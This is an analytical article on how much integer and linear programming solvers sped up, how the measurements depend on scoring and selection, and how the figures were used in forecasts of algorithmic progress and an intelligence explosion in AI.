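On air05 the gain came from processing each node faster, since the search tree did not shrink. The new solver solved neos1171737 without branching, in under three seconds, down from 32 hours.

The factor of 50 excludes the instances that the old solvers could not solve. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 instances in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. (The study gives this number as 156 in one place, but its figure of 62 percent matches 149.) The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on these instances and solved 123 of them in under ten minutes. Of the 149, 105 were solved by all three new solvers, so the result does not depend on one exceptional program.

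More time would not have helped the old solvers much. They usually finished within two hours or not at all, and only 14 instances in the whole test set took them between two and 24 hours.

### How the scoring rule moves the result

It is tempting to combine the two groups of instances into one number. Koch and colleagues show why they refuse to. Some benchmarks punish failure by counting an unsolved run as several times the time limit. With a penalty of 10 and a limit of one hour, for example, a failed run counts as ten hours. They applied different limits and penalties to the same old and new solvers on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set:

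| A failed run counts as | Limit of 1 hour | Limit of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The speedup ranges from 37 to 8,125, depending on how heavily failures are penalized. If the old solver fails on two instances out of three and the new one on none, making the penalty for each failure ten times larger multiplies the average speedup by $10^{2/3}$, or about 4.6. This part of the result is arbitrary because the choice of penalty is arbitrary.

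The study therefore reports two results: a speedup factor of 50 on problems that both old and new solvers finish, and a count of 149 problems that only the new solvers finish. The speedup has a clear meaning, and so does the count once the reader knows the time limit, though two results are less convenient to quote than one.

### Tuning, selection and luck

Developers use MIPLIB to improve their solvers as well as to compare them. Koch and colleagues write that vendors competed fiercely in public benchmarks and tuned heavily for the 2010 and 2017 editions, so the results may overstate progress. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch make the same point about MIPLIB's counts of solved instances. In the 2022 study, the speedup on the MIPLIB 2017 instances was not markedly different from that on the 2010 instances, which vendors had had much longer to tune for. This is mild evidence that tuning doesn't explain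 most of the gain, although the newer instances had also been public for two years by 2020.

The default settings may also favour the new solvers. Vendors now choose defaults more carefully, so expert tuning might have helped the old solvers more, although the new ones have more settings to adjust. The potential gains are large in either case. A vendor's report, *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023), describes a tool that changes CPLEX's settings automatically. With it, CPLEX 12.9 solved 232 of the 240 benchmark instances. This result shows how much settings matter, and also how well a solver can do on a public test set when its settings are chosen for that set.

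The choice of instances biases the measured speedup in two opposite directions. People rarely submit problems that a solver finished at the first attempt, so libraries collect difficult ones, and the instances that were difficult for old solvers produce the largest speedups. But people also formulate their problems in ways that current solvers can handle. Libraries therefore contain few formulations that were impractical for every solver of the time, and the measured speedup largely misses the gains when later solvers make them practical.

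To measure the effect of chance, Koch and colleagues took the instances that both the old and new solvers could solve, shuffled the order of variables and constraints ten times, and measured how widely the number of nodes varied. The new solvers varied less on a single thread, with an average score of 0.070 compared with 0.138 for the old solvers. With eight threads, the new solvers' score rose to 0.114 because parallel runs are less predictable. Random variation of this size could noticeably change the speedup factor for one instance, but it could not produce an average factor of 50 over 105 instances.

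### Linear programs

Progress on LPs followed a different timeline. Bixby estimates that CPLEX's LP algorithms became 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, based on the fastest of three algorithms for each model. Computers became 1,600 times faster over the same period, for a combined speedup of 5.28 million. (His paper prints the multiplication with 2,000 instead of 1,600, but the total matches 1,600.)

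The 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve a production-planning model with 1.6 million variables. On the same computer, the 1997 version took an hour and a half, and the 2003 version took 59 seconds. All three used the same basic algorithm, the primal simplex method that George Dantzig proposed in the 1940s, so the whole 43,500-fold speedup came from better implementation.

After that, progress slowed sharply. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard LP algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004. Koch and colleagues found that the solvers of 2020 were only nine times as fast as those of about 2001 on 56 LPs that both could solve within a day. Even this may overstate the speedup, because they chose instances known to give existing solvers trouble. They add that a given algorithm in a given solver often did not become faster at all. The gain came from improvement in the fastest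 option available.

Given enough time and memory, the old programs could solve every LP in the test that the new ones could. A speedup factor therefore measures nearly all of the progress on LPs, apart from the ability to handle much larger problems. It leaves out more of the progress on MIPs, because the old solvers could not finish 149 of the benchmark instances in a day.

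## How Katja Grace's 2013 report and later work on AI used the figures

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gathered records of how software had improved, including the CPLEX figures, as evidence about the future of AI. The report was a response to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems do so faster still. If intelligence becomes a matter of software, it can improve as quickly as algorithms do, so the history of algorithms might indicate the pace. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. Whether progress is smooth also matters, because a sudden jump could put one developer far ahead of the rest.

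The six domains are Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula; game playing (chess and Go); factoring large numbers; physics simulations; operations research, which includes MIP; and machine learning. Overall, Grace, who calls the report "a collection of first glances", found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware and tended to arrive in small steps.

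### The evidence on MIP

Most of the MIP evidence comes from a lecture Bixby gave in Montréal in 2010, and none of it comes from a run on MIPLIB. Grace reprints the lecture's chart of the 1,852-model version of Bixby's CPLEX test.

The same lecture supplied Gurobi's internal tests of its first three versions, released between May 2009 and April 2010. Grace observes that the step from version 2.0 to 3.0 brought less progress relative to the time it took than the previous step. *1000X MIP Tricks* (Bixby 2012) gives speedups of 2.2 for the first step and 2.9 for the second, while Bixby's 2015 slides give 2.4 and 2.2. These figures vary too much for three versions to show whether progress was slowing.

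The third item is a single production-planning problem from a 2009 talk by the Berlin mathematician Martin Grötschel. Solving it became about twice as fast every year from 1988 to 1997, and 2.1 times as fast every year from then until 2003. Grace says Grötschel very likely chose the example for its large speedup. The problem is probably an LP rather than a MIP, because the rates match those of the production-planning LP that the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve.

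Grötschel's example also circulates in a more dramatic form. According to a report quoted in the online thread *does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware*, the model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement, with faster computers contributing a factor of roughly 1,000. The 82 years is an extrapolation, equal to 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000.

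### Did solvers double in speed every year?

Grace concludes that some MIP algorithms roughly doubled in speed each year, but warns that MIP drew attention only after it had improved so much. More generally, Grace trusts competitions planned in advance more than retrospective tests. For example, in SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, solvers needed something like 10 percent less time each year, while surveys using problems chosen afterwards showed much faster progress. At 10 percent a year, solvers would become about 5 times faster over 16 years. The choice of domains has a similar weakness. In an online discussion of the report, also titled *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, one participant thought Grace had picked them largely because data was easily available, "so as to start under the streetlight".

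The yearly doubling depends heavily on which measurement one uses:

| Comparison | Speedup | Period | One doubling every |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11, steps multiplied | 29,000 | 16 years | 13 months |
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11, compared directly | 67.9 | 16 years | 32 months |
| Solvers of about 2001 and 2020, on MIPs both solve | 50 | about 20 years | 42 months |
| The same years, on LPs both solve | 9 | about 20 years | 76 months |

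Only the chained CPLEX figure supports a doubling every year. The direct figure understates the speedup, but excluding the models that neither version solved still gives a factor of only roughly 360, or a doubling every 23 months. The time limit makes that factor too low as well, so speed may have doubled every year up to 2007, but that rate is at the optimistic end of a wide range.

### Software against hardware

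Grace's 50 to 100 percent only makes sense on a logarithmic scale, since software and hardware speedups multiply. One counts doublings on each side. For MIPs between 2001 and 2020, the software factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings and the hardware factor of 20 is 4.3, so software contributed about 1.3 times as much as hardware:

$$\frac{\log 50}{\log 20}\approx 1.3,\qquad \frac{\log 9}{\log 20}\approx 0.7 .$$

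The second ratio, for LPs, falls inside Grace's range, and the MIP ratio falls above it. Bixby's totals for 1991 to 2012, which are 475,000 for algorithms and 2,000 for machines, give MIP a still higher ratio, 1.7. The hardware speedup is also uncertain. With the factor of 9 that applies when other work keeps the new computer busy, the ratios for 2001 to 2020 rise to 1.8 for MIPs and 1.0 for LPs.

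*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared new SAT solvers on 20-year-old computers with 20-year-old solvers on new computers. The idea came from a thought experiment about MIP. The two combinations solved similar numbers of instances, which suggests a ratio of software gains to hardware gains of around 1.

Hardware and algorithmic progress aren't entirely separate, although a ratio like this treats them as if they were. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), an early attempt to build on Grace's estimate that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, points out that faster hardware also speeds up algorithmic research, because researchers can run more experiments.

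### The jump in 1998

CPLEX 6.5 does not fit well with a pattern of smooth progress. Released only about a year after version 5.0, it brought a more than tenfold speedup, which would take over three years at one doubling a year. Together with the early upgrades to versions 2.1 and 3.0, it accounts for half the doublings between 1991 and 2007. Grace notes in the conclusion that some MIP versions brought more than five times as much progress as others, but in the abstract she reports only the general finding of a relatively smooth curve.

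In his 2012 slides, Bixby broke down the jump using 78 models that were unsolvable before version 6.5 and took less than 1,000 seconds with it. Cutting planes contributed a factor of 33.3, presolve 7.7 and better selection of the variable to branch on 2.7. Three other changes contributed 1.3 or less each. A few ideas therefore produced most of the speedup, which bears on Grace's question of whether progress comes from large insights or from tinkering. But since the ideas were old, the research may well have advanced smoothly even though users saw its effect all at once.

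A record of progress also looks smoother when it averages over more problems, because a large jump on one problem barely changes the average. For example, one of Gurobi's techniques stops two branches of the search from covering the same solutions. It cut the time for one model from over 10,000 seconds to 0.01, a factor of a million, but it affected only 35 of 510 test models, and the median gain on those was about 1 percent. A millionfold speedup on one model out of 510 raises the geometric mean by less than 3 percent.

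### From solvers to neural networks

Hernandez and Brown (2020) compare the MIP trend with their own measurement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. At OpenAI, they counted the arithmetic operations needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in neural networks. By 2019 the number had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. They report that MIP speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years, and they call this trend surprisingly consistent, partly because it averages over many problems.

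Hernandez and Brown use the parallel to suggest that an "algorithmic Moore's Law" may exist for important optimization problems. They argue that long-run exponential progress is more plausible if neural networks continue an older trend. This argument depends on the chained CPLEX figure. Hernandez and Brown take Moore's law to be a doubling about every two years. A doubling time of 13 months for MIP solvers is much faster than that, 23 months is about the same, and 32 months is slower.

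They describe MIPs as "a subset of linear programming", which is backwards, since LPs are the special case. Their view that Bixby's time limit makes the overall estimate conservative is a bigger problem, because it is true of a direct comparison but not necessarily of a chained one. They warn that Bixby had an incentive to show large gains, and that they know of no related field where measured progress was greater over the period.

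Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, cite both Bixby and the 2001 to 2020 study as precedents. From about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023, they estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. They start from a formula for a model's error,

$$L = E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

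where $N$ is the model's size, $D$ is the amount of training data and the other letters are constants. Then they let the effective values of $N$ and $D$ grow exponentially with the year of publication, and fit the rate. Smooth progress is therefore an assumption of the method. When they allowed the rate to change once, the estimates before and after differed markedly only for a break at the start of 2017, the year in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared. They add that their data are too sparse to rule out smaller changes.

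Their rate implies a gain of about 22,000 times if extended over nine years. They observe no gain as large as 10,000 times in their data, and they advise caution about the extrapolation.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the estimated 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small models with individual improvements removed. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. Including published estimates for improvements they could not test still left the total under 100.

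Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that at 2023 training budgets, the switch reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 350, and all the improvements together reduce it by a factor of about 3,400. They conclude that progress looks more like occasional jumps than steady improvement. Their total is sensitive to the extrapolation, since their largest models had only about 29 million parameters.

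The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train ever larger transformers that all use the same refinement, which doubles efficiency at any size. Efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it doesn't grow when compared with an ordinary transformer.

For MIP solvers too, the gain depends on how hard the task is, and multiplying the gains measured at separate steps can give a very different result from a direct comparison.

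### Running time and training compute

The doubling times are still hard to compare because the two measures cover different things. A solver's running time is how long it takes to solve one instance, and the user has to run the solver again for each new one. Training compute is the computation used once to build a model, and it excludes the computation needed to run the model afterwards.

Running time also depends on how well a program uses memory and the processor, so it reflects speedups that a count of arithmetic operations would miss. Gundlach and colleagues make this point about FlashAttention, a technique that makes training faster without reducing the number of operations.

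Success is also measured differently in the two fields. A MIP solver has to prove that its answer is optimal, and an old solver may never do so on a hard instance. Language models improve gradually with more compute, so researchers can estimate how much an old design would have needed to match a new one. A solver stuck on a hard instance shows no such gradual improvement from which to make an estimate. Better training data can also lower the compute a language model needs, and Ho and colleagues cannot separate that gain from the effect of better algorithms. Tests on fixed MIP instances don't have this problem because they involve no training data.

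### From speed to returns on research

Recent work on the intelligence explosion focuses less on how fast software improves than on how much a given amount of research improves it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, measure this with a number $r$, roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI systems did all the research, progress would speed up if $r$ were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI, with substantial uncertainty. If $r$ stayed that high and nothing else limited progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

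The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill consider the data and assumptions in this debate less reliable than most people realize. Data from other kinds of software are also scarce. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the chess program Stockfish because it is one of the few with a detailed record.

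In 2013, Grace wanted to relate progress to effort but found mostly data on results, and Bixby's chart doesn't show how many people worked on each CPLEX version. Even with that number, the result could depend on which speedup is used. If, for illustration, total effort on MIP solvers grew 100-fold (6.6 doublings) between 1991 and 2007, the chained factor of 29,000 would give an $r$ of 2.2, and the direct factor of 67.9 would give 0.9.
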